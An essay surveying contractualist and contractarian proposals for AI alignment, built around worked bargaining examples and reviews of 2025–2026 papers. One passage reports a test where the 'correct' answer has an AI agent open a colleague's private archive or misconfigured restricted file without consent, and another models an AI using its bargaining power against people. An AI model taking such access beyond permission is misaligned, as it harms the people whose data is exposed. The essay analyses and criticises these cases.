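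Gabriel and Keeling developed the idea further in 2025. They object that developers who simply tell an AI to be helpful and harmless overlook the need to justify its behaviour to the people it affects. Because those people disagree about what is valuable, Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that result from a fair process.

This proposal is contractualist by all three tests. The parties want terms they can justify to one another, they take part as equals regardless of bargaining power, and each can object that the principles treat her claim unfairly.

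Gauthier uses "claim" to mean the most that a bargainer could get, but in the fair treatment of claims it means something a person is owed, which can be stronger or weaker. Suppose Ada and Ben both want the AI's one spare hour, and Ben could easily get the same help elsewhere. That improves his bargaining position, since he loses little if the talks fail, but it probably weakens his claim in this second sense, because he needs the hour less.

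Designers who reject bargaining must still decide how to treat unequal claims fairly. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* defends using randomness in automated decisions. It follows the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If Ada's claim to the hour is twice as strong as Ben's, a lottery could give her a two-thirds chance of getting it. If she needs the hour for pain relief and he wants it for a film, Scanlon's test might instead give it to her outright.

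### Mutual benefit and justification together

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is harder to classify. Its practical argument, that self-interested developers can accept norms from which they all gain, is contractarian. But the paper also leans towards Scanlon's test, and it favours agreement partly because agreement respects "the individuality of persons", a point contractualists make against utilitarians.

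Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also lean towards contractualism when they criticise the common practice of training models on people's combined preferences between answers. They argue that this confuses a person's judgement about a particular norm with what she prefers all things considered. For example, Ben might prefer an answer that quotes Ada's private messages because it helps him win an argument, while admitting that it violates her privacy. A bargaining theorist needs to know what Ben prefers, but someone looking for norms that people can justify to one another would learn more from his admission.

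The two sides of the proposal are compatible as long as every stakeholder gains from the norms that nobody could reasonably reject. They conflict in the case of Dana, the severely disabled woman who has nothing to bargain with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate the standards, and Dana is one of them because the AI affects her care. Suppose a norm gives her carers an hour of the AI's time each day and brings Ada and Ben nothing in return. The stated leaning of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggests that Dana should get the hour, but they could then no longer tell self-interested developers that everyone gains from the agreement, which was their main reason for thinking it achievable.

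### A toolbox for approximating a bargain

Levine and colleagues give the most detailed proposal, which they call resource-rational contractualism. "Resource-rational" means making good use of limited time, information and computing power. An AI cannot assemble everyone affected by each decision, so it should use methods that need fewer resources and come close to what those people would have agreed to.

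They have in mind a contractarian agreement, which must be better for each party than its best outside option, and they add that it must be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. The second condition may rule out some of what Buchanan allows. But the formula for mutual benefit refers only to a "non-cooperative baseline", so the designers would have to decide whether that means Ada's position before or after Ben's raids.

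The methods vary in two ways. The AI can bring people together to bargain, simulate their bargaining, or reuse an earlier result. The bargain can settle one case, a rule for many cases, or the weight each person's welfare should get.

| What the bargain settles | People bargain | The AI simulates a bargain | The AI reuses a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Citizens' assemblies | Virtual bargaining | Precedents |
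| Weights on people's welfare | Public health bodies dividing scarce resources | Modelling implied valuation | Stored weights |
| A rule | Legislatures | Universalization | Stored rules |

In virtual bargaining, the AI models each party's interests and works out what the parties would agree to. The AI models implied valuation by estimating how much weight a person would think a decision gave to her welfare. Universalization means imagining that everyone followed a rule and asking whether the result would be acceptable.

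Following stored rules takes little computation, but the rules can go wrong in unusual cases. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, an AI that understands the rule as a stand-in for the neighbours' agreement could make an exception. Both traditions can accept this, since the neighbours have actually consented. The case is harder to judge if the AI only predicts that they would consent.

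### What the formula rewards

Levine and colleagues suggest the Nash solution as a measure of the ideal agreement. For Ada and Ben, starting from (0,0), this is again (60,80), where the product of their gains is 4,800. The AI should then choose the method m that maximizes

E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C],

where Δu₁ is the first person's gain from the arrangement that the method leads to, C is the cost of using the method, and E stands for the expected value, given what the AI doesn't know.

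Burdensome methods can be worthwhile because they provide information. Suppose the AI will make films for Ben but doesn't know which of two genres he likes. If it guesses right, he gains 80, and if it guesses wrong, he gains nothing. Ada gains 60 either way. The expected product of their gains is 2,400 if the AI guesses and 4,800 if it asks him. The AI should therefore ask unless asking would reduce the product by more than 2,400.

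But it isn't clear what units the deduction for computing is in. Suppose a stored rule leads to utilities of (50, 83.3), with a product of about 4,167 and a deduction of 10, while simulating a bargain leads to (60, 80), with a product of 4,800 and a deduction of 500. The simulation scores higher, at 4,300 to the rule's 4,157. Now divide all of Ben's utilities by ten, which describes the same preferences. The simulation scores 480 − 500 = −20 and the rule about 407, so the AI should use the rule instead. Nash's own solution does not depend on the scale, but the choice does once a fixed amount is subtracted. One could repair the formula by using percentages of the largest product, since the rule achieves 87 percent on either scale, but somebody would still have to decide how much computing each percentage point justifies.

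The product can also rank a harmful arrangement above a beneficial one. If Ada and Ben each lose 10, their losses multiply to 100, which is higher than the 81 they would score by each gaining 9. Levine and colleagues define a contract as something that benefits everyone, so they can exclude such arrangements, as Nash did.

Outcomes in which both people lose are harder to exclude when the AI is uncertain. Suppose there is a 55 percent chance that a plan makes both people gain 10 and a 45 percent chance that it makes both lose 10. Each person's expected gain is 1, so the plan counts as mutually beneficial. The product is 100 whether both gain or both lose, so the expected product is also 100, and the formula ranks the plan above a certain gain of 9 each. Nash's theory avoids this by multiplying the expected gains, which gives 1 for the plan and 81 for the certain gain.

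Unlike a real bargain, the formula includes every affected agent, so Dana counts even though Ada and Ben have no reason to negotiate with her. If an arrangement gives Ada 60 and Ben 80 but leaves Dana worse off by 1, the product is −4,800 and the AI should reject it. Doubling a small gain for Dana raises the product as much as doubling Ada's. Levine and colleagues have in effect combined a contractarian rule for dividing benefits with a more contractualist view of who has to benefit. The drawback is that if anyone gains nothing, the product is zero, even if a thousand other people gain a great deal.

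### Testing the shortcuts

Levine and colleagues tested whether prompts could make language models reason in these ways. They developed the prompts on 130 stories about a man called Hank, whose neighbour is on holiday and out of reach. A rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to the neighbour's property. In the hard cases, the stranger offers more than $1 million for slight damage, such as replacing one flower with a plastic one. In the easy cases, the stranger offers less than $20 for serious damage, such as pouring concrete down the drains.

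They then used a language model to help write 240 stories about AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. In one hard case, an AI assistant can keep a project on schedule only by retrieving a work email from the private archive of Chloe, a team member who cannot be reached. Staying on schedule would secure a $1.2 million bonus pool and everyone's jobs, including hers.

Four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) answered yes or no to each story under four prompts.

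| Prompt | Accuracy | Computing used |
|---|---|---|
| Give a moral judgement | Reasonable, but lower on hard cases | Very little |
| Find and apply a rule | High on easy cases, low on hard ones | Little |
| Simulate a bargain | Nearly perfect on both | Most |
| Choose between rule and bargain | High on easy cases, better than rules on hard ones | In between |

The last prompt helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive under the first two prompts but agreed under the other two. Levine and colleagues count agreeing as correct.

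These results show that the models can follow different procedures and save effort by choosing between them, but not that simulated bargaining finds the morally right answer. The models were nearly perfect when the bargaining prompt told them to maximize mutual benefit and ignore prior assumptions about rights and virtue, but Levine and colleagues had marked answers correct if they achieved mutual benefit.

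Even by a contractarian standard, Hank's hard cases are doubtful. In a hypothetical bargain, the neighbour would readily accept a plastic flower in return for part of the million dollars, but nobody has to make that payment. The stranger pays Hank, who can use the money however he likes. If he keeps it all, the neighbour has lost a flower and gained nothing.

A contractualist would also object to the prompt's instruction to assume that the model's answer won't necessarily set a precedent, because Scanlon's test applies to principles rather than single acts. Chloe might not mind one search for one email, but she has more reason to mind an AI that may open her archive whenever it predicts she would agree, especially since the prediction could be wrong. In another hard case, the supposedly correct answer is for an AI to read a colleague's restricted file because someone has set the folder's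 permissions incorrectly. Many developers would want their agents to refuse.

Levine and colleagues allow in a footnote that reasonable rejection could replace mutual benefit as the ideal. The table of methods would then need little change, since an AI could store rules that people cannot reasonably reject just as it stores the results of bargains. But the formula would have to be dropped, and some of the answers in the test might have to be dropped too.

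### When the AI is one of the bargainers

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies bargaining theory to humans and AI systems themselves. It examines the idea that mutual dependence could substitute for alignment, because an AI that needs people would have reason to treat them well. The parties are contractarian, in that their disagreement point reflects what each can do to the other as well as what each could achieve alone, as in Nash's 1953 work on threats.

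Suppose the payoffs to people and an AI can add up to 100. If neither has anything without the other, Nash's rule gives each side 50. Now suppose the AI can get 60 on its own while leaving people at −20. Cooperation would then add 60 to the total, and splitting that gain equally would leave people with 10 and the AI with 90. If the AI could get more than 100 alone, it would have nothing to gain from any deal people could offer.

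The paper concludes that mutualism itself requires some alignment. If an AI cares enough about what people want, it won't use its full bargaining power against them. If the AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party is whoever controls it, so the same calculation could describe a company bargaining with everyone else.

### Programming reasonable rejection

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) starts from Scanlon instead. The framework is meant for home assistants and social robots, which may have to decide whether to reveal sensitive information or whose needs come first. Given a proposed action, the program generates each person's reasons for and against it. In each reason, it must state how the action promotes or violates one value for one person.

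Suppose the AI is deciding whether to stop monitoring Ada for an hour to finish a film for Ben. It first checks whether each effect is serious enough, by the standards of the person concerned, to count as a reason. It then builds one argument against stopping, based on Ada's health, and one in favour, based on Ben's enjoyment. These arguments conflict, so the AI needs a ranking to decide which one defeats the other. Extra reasons on one side make no difference, because the AI does not add reasons up.

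Marcos-Vidal and colleagues would compare people's reasons one at a time, which matches Scanlon's original theory more closely than his present one. If an AI could help either Ada or nine others with her illness, this comparison would produce a tie. Under Scanlon's present theory, the AI should help the nine.

They also measure how much an action matters from each person's perspective. This helps an AI respect differences between people, but it departs from Scanlon's use of generic reasons. If Ben treats any interruption to his films as a serious violation of his autonomy, the program may count him as having a strong reason to object.

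Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend virtual bargaining as a practical bridge to Scanlon's test. They think the two are closely alike because both involve considering an action from everyone's standpoint. The two can still reach different answers. After Ben's raids, an accurate simulation of Ada would accept terms that reward raiding, although she could reasonably reject the principle behind them. To approximate Scanlon's test, the simulation would have to remove the effects of Ben's power before the bargaining begins.

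*Bounded Morality* (2026) reduces contractualism to one formula. An AI adds up each person's welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less, and chooses the action that makes the lowest total as high as possible. If Ada's and Ben's utilities are comparable, this gives (66.7, 66.7) regardless of where bargaining would have started, so Ben gains nothing by raiding.

But helping the worst-off person can mean overriding the strongest objection. Suppose one policy gives Ada 20 and Ben 90, while another gives her 21 and him 40. The formula selects the second. Ada can object that the first policy denies her 1 point, and Ben can object that the second denies him 50. Scanlon's parties could give Ada's objection some extra weight because she is worse off, but they need not let one point outweigh fifty. The formula also covers only people the AI represents, and *Bounded Morality* describes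 contractualist strategies as concentrating on a small number of stakeholders, which could easily leave out Dana.

### The 2026 exchange

The theory behind the toolbox began as an account of human psychology. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, proposes that people approximate the agreements rational bargainers would reach, using rules and welfare comparisons as efficient shortcuts. In June 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published replies from other researchers, along with a response.

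Levine, Chater and colleagues cite Gauthier and Rawls together, but they describe agreement as a bargain in which people with poor alternatives get less. They point out that a poor customer who badly needs bread will still pay a rich baker for it, although total welfare would be higher if the baker gave it away. In a footnote, they acknowledge that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights. That intuition is hard to explain with their theory, whereas a contractualist would start from it.

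They also say that Nash's rule gives more to a person who needs more to get the same benefit, but their own example doesn't support this as a general claim. They imagine dividing ten tokens between two players, one of whom values each token at $1 and the other at $2. Nash's rule gives each player five tokens, so the first gets $5 and the second $10. The rule's result doesn't depend on the units in which benefits are measured, so it doesn't compensate the first player for getting less from each token.

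Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, who accuse the theory of conflating the two traditions, add that it fails to account for how moral standards affect people's reasoning while they bargain. Ben might not press his advantage because he thinks doing so would be unfair. Fairness would then help produce the agreement, so we couldn't use the agreement to explain where fairness came from.

Another commentary names the distinction in its title, *Contractarian partiality, contractualist impartiality, and the question of falsifiability*. Falsifiability matters here because a theory that may appeal to either kind of agreement can explain almost any judgement. If people side with the stronger party, as Le Pargneux and Cushman found, a theorist can say they simulated a bargain, and if they side with someone in urgent need, the theorist can say they recognized a complaint. To test the theory, researchers would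 have to predict which kind of agreement people will follow.

In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two scenarios. More than 80 percent judged the outcome that Nash's theory recommends in one scenario to be immoral, and so did the largest group of respondents in the other. The finding shows that an outcome can be rational for bargainers and still strike most observers as wrong. However, two scenarios can't settle how people judge bargains in general, and Levine, Chater and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged divisions close to Nash's to be fair.

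Animals and future generations can't bargain. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory cannot easily explain people's judgements about them. A contractualist has only a partial advantage here, since Scanlon's test leaves out animals and has trouble with future people.

Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, come closest to addressing the dispute about starting points. They argue that a comprehensive theory must address whether existing distributions of resources and power are just, as well as what people would agree to given their alternatives. They also cite evidence that people often accept outcomes they would otherwise reject when the procedure is fair. A fair procedure, among other things, can be corrected and gives those affected a voice. An AI that simulates Ada's side of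 a bargain may predict her terms correctly and still deprive her of a voice.

Another weakness of simulation is that an AI trained on human negotiations may learn the negotiators' errors. Negotiators tend to overestimate how fair their own position is and how much others will agree with it, and Mullen and Bauman note that these errors can persist even after negotiating. The AI could also learn to predict the errors, and it would then have to decide whether to simulate Ben as he is or as he would be without them.

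In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest modifying the theory to centre on impartial deliberation. They think the modified version could both identify principles for alignment and help AI systems reason efficiently. Both are also among the twelve people who wrote the AI proposal built on mutual benefit, which Levine and colleagues published in conference proceedings the following month. So a more contractualist ideal has support even within that group.

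This change would matter most where power is unequal. In a simulated bargain, Ben could use his inherited AI to get better terms from Ada, but impartial deliberators might not allow this.

*Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026) replies to commentaries on the theory, which it credits with clarifying the theory's limitations and helping to revise it. It also discusses possible extensions, challenges and wider applications. An account of human judgement may only need to show that people sometimes bargain and sometimes look for justifications. AI developers also need to decide which a system should do when the two conflict.

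At least one benchmark, *MoReBench* (2025), tests Scanlon's contractualism and Gauthier's contractarianism separately. It includes 150 scenarios for five moral theories, including these two. For each scenario, people with training in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning under one theory, and a language model checked whether the tested models' reasoning met them. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, showed some partiality towards utilitarianism and Kantian deontology, possibly as a side effect of training. A developer who wants an AI to reason as a contractualist therefore can't assume that a generally capable model already will.

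### What developers have written down

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution. As Levine and colleagues describe the original method, a model criticizes and revises its answers using such a document. Developers then train it on the revised answers and on further judgements that an AI makes by the same standard. In their toolbox, a constitution is a set of stored rules, although these rules did not come from a bargain among Claude's users. Levine and colleagues would like rules to come from democratic processes where possible.

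In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept, and to take seriously those who would object. This standard is much closer to Scanlon's than to Gauthier's, since it does not refer to what people could get by refusing to agree. But it is weaker than Scanlon's, because a few people may still have reasonable grounds to reject a principle that a wide variety of people could accept.

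In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, alongside values such as care and minimizing harm. Models should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. This foundation does not closely resemble either tradition, because it concerns how an AI should serve people more than how people should settle their differences. If Ada tells the AI to spend the evening monitoring her medication and Ben tells it to spend it making a film, both instructions are clear signs of what somebody values, so the AI needs some other reason to follow one of them.

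## Fair limits first, bargaining within them

A developer who has to reconcile Ada's and Ben's instructions could use both traditions. Contractualist principles would set limits, and Ada and Ben would bargain within them. The limits would determine who takes part, where the bargaining starts and which outcomes are excluded. For example, they might reserve an hour of the AI's time each day for Dana's carers, start the bargaining from (0,0) regardless of what Ben has gained by raiding, and protect Ada's medical treatment. Buchanan also puts a constitution before later bargains, but his parties bargain over the constitution too, starting from the positions that conflict has left them in.

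### Why a contractualist could accept a bargain

Scanlon's test applies to principles, and one possible principle is that co-owners may settle certain questions by bargaining. Ada and Ben both have reason to want this principle, because they know what they care about better than a developer does and can find trades that an outsider would miss, such as Ben giving up his weekday films to have the AI to himself on Saturdays. If the limits have already dealt with the serious burdens, it is hard to see how either could reasonably reject it.

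Ada might still dislike the result. Suppose they settle on 70 points for her when another method would have given her 75. If the developer overturned every bargain that left someone 5 points worse off, she and Ben would lose much of their control over an AI they own. The complaint that bargaining power is morally arbitrary is also weaker here, because power affects only the choice among outcomes that both can accept.

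The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also allows political compromise within moral limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he thinks a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it through a properly constituted democratic process. That process may include fair compromises, but the law must not "contradict basic moral principles".

Mansbridge, in *Deliberative and Non-Deliberative Negotiations*, counts some negotiations as a form of democratic deliberation if, in their ideal form, nobody uses coercive power. She accepts that democracies also need other negotiations, which she would judge partly by how equal the parties' power is. By that standard, a ban on raiding might not be enough if Ben could still use his inherited AI to get better terms.

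### A floor of 65

Suppose the AI gives Ada's treatment enough attention to bring her to 65. She would still have an hour and three quarters of severe pain a day, but ordinary tablets would now control it and only make her drowsy. Ada could reasonably reject any principle that gave her less than 65. Above that level, her complaint about drowsiness is close enough to Ben's complaint about his films that they could bargain.

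This floor excludes the Nash outcome, (60,80), and allows Gauthier's, (66.7,66.7). But if Ada and Ben bargain after the developer has set the floor, the result depends on how the floor enters the calculation.

| What the floor does | Nash's rule | Gauthier's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no floor) | (60, 80) | (66.7, 66.7) |
| Excludes outcomes, but Ben may still claim 100 | (65, 70) | (66.7, 66.7) |
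| Excludes outcomes and any claim to them | (65, 70) | (74.1, 51.9) |
| Becomes Ada's starting point | (82.5, 35) | (82.5, 35) |

In the second and third rows, Ada still gets nothing if the talks fail. The product of gains keeps falling as outcomes move from (60,80) to (100,0), so Nash's rule picks the first outcome that the floor allows. With Ada at 65, Ben can get at most 70. If he may claim no more than that, he gets almost 15 points less under Gauthier's equal concessions than he would without the limit.

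In the last row, Ada keeps her 65 even without an agreement. Nash's rule then maximizes (a − 65)(200 − 2a), which is zero at a = 65 and a = 100 and largest halfway between them.

Ben would have seven hours of films a week at (65,70) but only three and a half at (82.5,35), so he can fairly ask which kind of floor Ada needs. He could say that she needs her treatment, not extra leverage over everything else, though the two are hard to separate. If the AI keeps treating her during the talks, she can safely hold out, but if it stops, she is safe only once they agree. The developer could guarantee her treatment and set a deadline, after which an arbitrator would choose among the outcomes the floor allows.

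### Moehler's minimum for people who share no morality

The philosopher Michael Moehler derives a floor from self-interest instead. In 2010 he argued that the Nash solution cannot keep cooperation stable when people deal with each other repeatedly. His stabilized Nash solution first gives everyone enough for their basic needs and then divides the rest according to bargaining power.

Moehler later made this rule part of a larger theory in *Minimal Morality* (2018). As Sudarshan (2022) explains in a review of the book, people who share moral ideals settle most disputes by those ideals, and Moehler says little about what those ideals should be. (*Between Traditional and Minimal Moralities*, a 2019 commentary, gives Rawls's theory as an example.) The bargained rule is a backup for people who share no such ideals, or have none. It applies only when arbitration and every other peaceful method have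 failed and the parties would otherwise fight.

Moehler sets out the argument for the rule in *Contractarianism: Morality, Rationality, and the Context of Choice* (2023). He imagines prudent people who want lasting peace and must choose a rule for future conflicts without knowing whether they will be the stronger or the weaker side. They expect everyone, including themselves, to use whatever power they have, so they choose Nash's rule as a realistic way to divide things. But they will not risk a rule that might leave them unable to survive, because people in that position would go back to taking what they need.

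Moehler makes the subsistence floor a starting point for bargaining, for the benefit of the weakest. If the rule guaranteed subsistence only as an outcome, the weakest might stay at that level forever while everyone else enjoyed the gains from peace. The weakest would then have little reason to join.

His floor covers subsistence, so it could be much lower than a contractualist's. Suppose Ada needs 30 to stay alive. The product (a − 30)(200 − 2a) is largest at a = 65, so the stabilized rule gives (65,70), the same result as Nash's rule with a contractualist floor of 65. If she needs only 20, the rule gives (60,80), the same as with no floor. Her pain affects the result only if it changes her bargaining position or threatens her survival.

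Edward McClennen, who developed the idea of the resolute chooser, wanted to replace Nash's rule with a theory in which fully rational people choose the most equal outcome on the frontier. According to Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2015), this theory rejects the usual idea that rational people maximize their own expected utility. If Ada's and Ben's units are comparable, McClennen's theory would give them (66.7,66.7). Moehler objects that McClennen already assumes moral constraints, which people without shared morals may not accept.

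### Muldoon and Southwood on deep disagreement

The philosopher Ryan Muldoon would rely on bargaining much more widely. He thinks people in diverse societies classify the world differently as well as wanting different things. *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, Scott's introduction to a symposium on Muldoon's book of the same name, gives the example of Devil's Tower in Wyoming, which is sacred to the Lakota and popular with climbers. A traditional Lakota believer may care little about the right to preach in public and a great deal about having the tower to herself during a ritual. She would give up some other public good if the climbers stayed away, but a uniform set of rights doesn't let her offer that trade.

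Muldoon would let groups bargain over such matters and renegotiate later, on two conditions. Every group must be better off by its own standards, and its share should be in proportion to what it contributes to society. The second condition would be bad for Dana, who contributes nothing to Ada and Ben's AI.

Several contributors to the symposium object to Muldoon's starting point. As Scott reports, Arnold Farr argues that Muldoon's bargaining treats a demand to correct past oppression like any other demand, even though people cannot bargain as equals until that oppression is corrected. Cynthia Stark argues that actual agreement gives the bargainers prudential reasons to accept the terms but does not morally justify those terms.

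Southwood, in *Contractualism and radical pluralism*, calls this kind of mistake the "concessional fallacy". A theorist commits it by making the imagined agreement so close to the real world that real injustices and prejudices shape the principles. Southwood also doubts that people who trade happily will bargain over basic institutions. He might buy cheese from a supporter of the French far-right politician Marine Le Pen, but would not make a deal with the same person about immigration policy.

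Southwood's own theory is deliberative contractualism, which is neither Hobbesian nor Kantian in the usual sense. Bocchiola describes its parties as perfectly rational people who see themselves as making the rules together and living under them, and who agree on a "common code". Southwood expects deliberation to expose their irrational and prejudiced attitudes, which they would then abandon. Ben would have to defend raiding to Ada rather than just say he likes it, and he would probably fail.

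This might let a developer set limits with fewer moral assumptions than Scanlon needs. But a clever and consistent Ben could withstand a good deal of questioning, unless deliberating well already includes treating Ada as having equal authority. If it does, the description of the parties contains an important moral assumption.

Southwood's ideal parties advise people as they really are, so they could tell Ada and Ben to bargain within limits instead of debating the value of films every evening.

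### Why would the strong accept the limits?

Ben may see no reason to accept a floor that only Ada needs. Uncertainty about who will be stronger can give him one only if he is actually uncertain. Moehler also assumes rough natural equality, so that even the strong have something to fear from the weak. This assumption is less plausible if one side controls a powerful AI.

Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, make the objection precise with an example. Rowan and Collins have 100 units to divide, and each needs 30 to live. If they fight, Rowan gets 50 and Collins nothing. Nash's rule gives each of them what they would get by fighting plus half of the remaining 50, so Rowan gets 75 and Collins gets 25, which is less than she needs to live. Under the stabilized rule, as Messina and Wiens understand it, Rowan gets 45 and Collins 55, so Rowan would rather fight. They prove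 that the stronger party prefers to fight whenever Nash's rule leaves the weaker party with less than she needs to live. When Nash's rule leaves her with more than that, the stronger party doesn't need to give her more to keep the peace.

The proof depends on counting the floor twice, though. It gives Collins the 30 units she lacks, then divides the remaining 70 as if she could get another 30 by refusing. If the floor is counted once, her fallback is 30 and Rowan's is 50, and they split the other 20 equally. Rowan gets 60 and Collins 40, so he does better than by fighting. The objection still holds if Rowan could get 80 by fighting, because no division would match that and leave Collins with 30.

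Messina and Wiens also raise the familiar problem that rationality alone doesn't determine a single rule, since prudent people could just as well agree to a fixed split of, say, three eighths to five eighths.

Moehler replies that he never meant to derive morality from rational choice theory alone, and that his argument also assumes a strong interest in lasting peace. He thinks his critics' model neglects the gains that peace makes possible and the chance that someone who falls below the minimum will not survive. His reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it restricts the argument to people who value peace very highly. Sudarshan points out that some religious believers and committed socialists would rather refuse to cooperate than compromise their ideals.

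Self-interest can support a floor in another way. Louaas (2021), in *Morality and Equality from Rationality Alone*, models a joint venture as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and finds that people can sustain it only if they share the income equally enough. Suppose Ada and Ben earn 100 units a month together. Either could cheat and take 60 for one month, after which they would get 10 a month each. If there is always a nine in ten chance of another month, Ada can expect ten months. Cheating would bring her 60 + 9 × 10 = 150 over that time, so she will keep the deal only if she gets at least 15 a month. Ben can therefore take at most 85 without giving her a reason to cheat.

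This gives Ben a reason to leave her something, but the amount depends on the damage she can do rather than on what she needs. If a shared AI made cheating impossible, she would accept anything above 10. Dana has no way to disrupt the venture, so she would have no floor.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by making the limits a condition of using the AI. Even if Ben dislikes the floor, he has reason to accept it as long as he does better with it than he would by leaving. With a floor of 65 he can get up to 70, so he would stay even if he had another AI worth 40 to him.

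If Ben's other AI were worth 75, he would leave and Ada would get nothing. Without the floor, she could have offered him slightly more than 75 and kept almost 62.5 for herself. The developer could let her waive the floor in such a case, but Ben would then have a reason to exaggerate how good his alternative is, so the developer would need to check his claim first.

### Would anything be left to bargain over?

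The floor of 65 assumed that Ada had her tablets. Without them, only the AI can relieve her severe pain, so Scanlon's test sets a higher floor. With a floor of 80, Ben can get at most 40. With a floor of 100, only one outcome is left, so the contractualist limit leaves nothing to bargain over.

Muldoon expects contractualists to have the opposite problem. As Southwood reconstructs the argument, if contractualists include everyone's actual views, the parties will agree on very little, but including only people with liberal values would give everyone else little reason to follow the resulting principles. Including everyone's views would leave plenty to bargain over, but it might not protect Ada's treatment.

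Southwood thinks careful deliberation would produce more agreement than Muldoon expects. As an example, he says that he and a friend often went to the cinema together despite having different ideas about what films are for. If Southwood is right, contractualists can protect Ada without excluding people who disagree with them. But the more questions contractualist principles settle, the fewer are left for Ada and Ben to bargain over.

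Contractualists can keep the principles general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas describes the basic liberties in his theory as "unsaturated placeholders", which citizens have to fill in for their own circumstances. Similarly, a principle might require the AI to relieve Ada's severe pain without specifying how, so that she and Ben can agree on the means. If a night nurse could do part of the work, Ben might pay for one in return for using the AI in the evenings. A rule that reserved a fixed number of the AI's hours for Ada would prevent this trade, even though both would gain from it.

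Even when only the AI can help her, she and Ben can bargain over what he gets in return for his films, such as first use of the AI if she recovers, as long as he cannot interrupt her treatment to get better terms.
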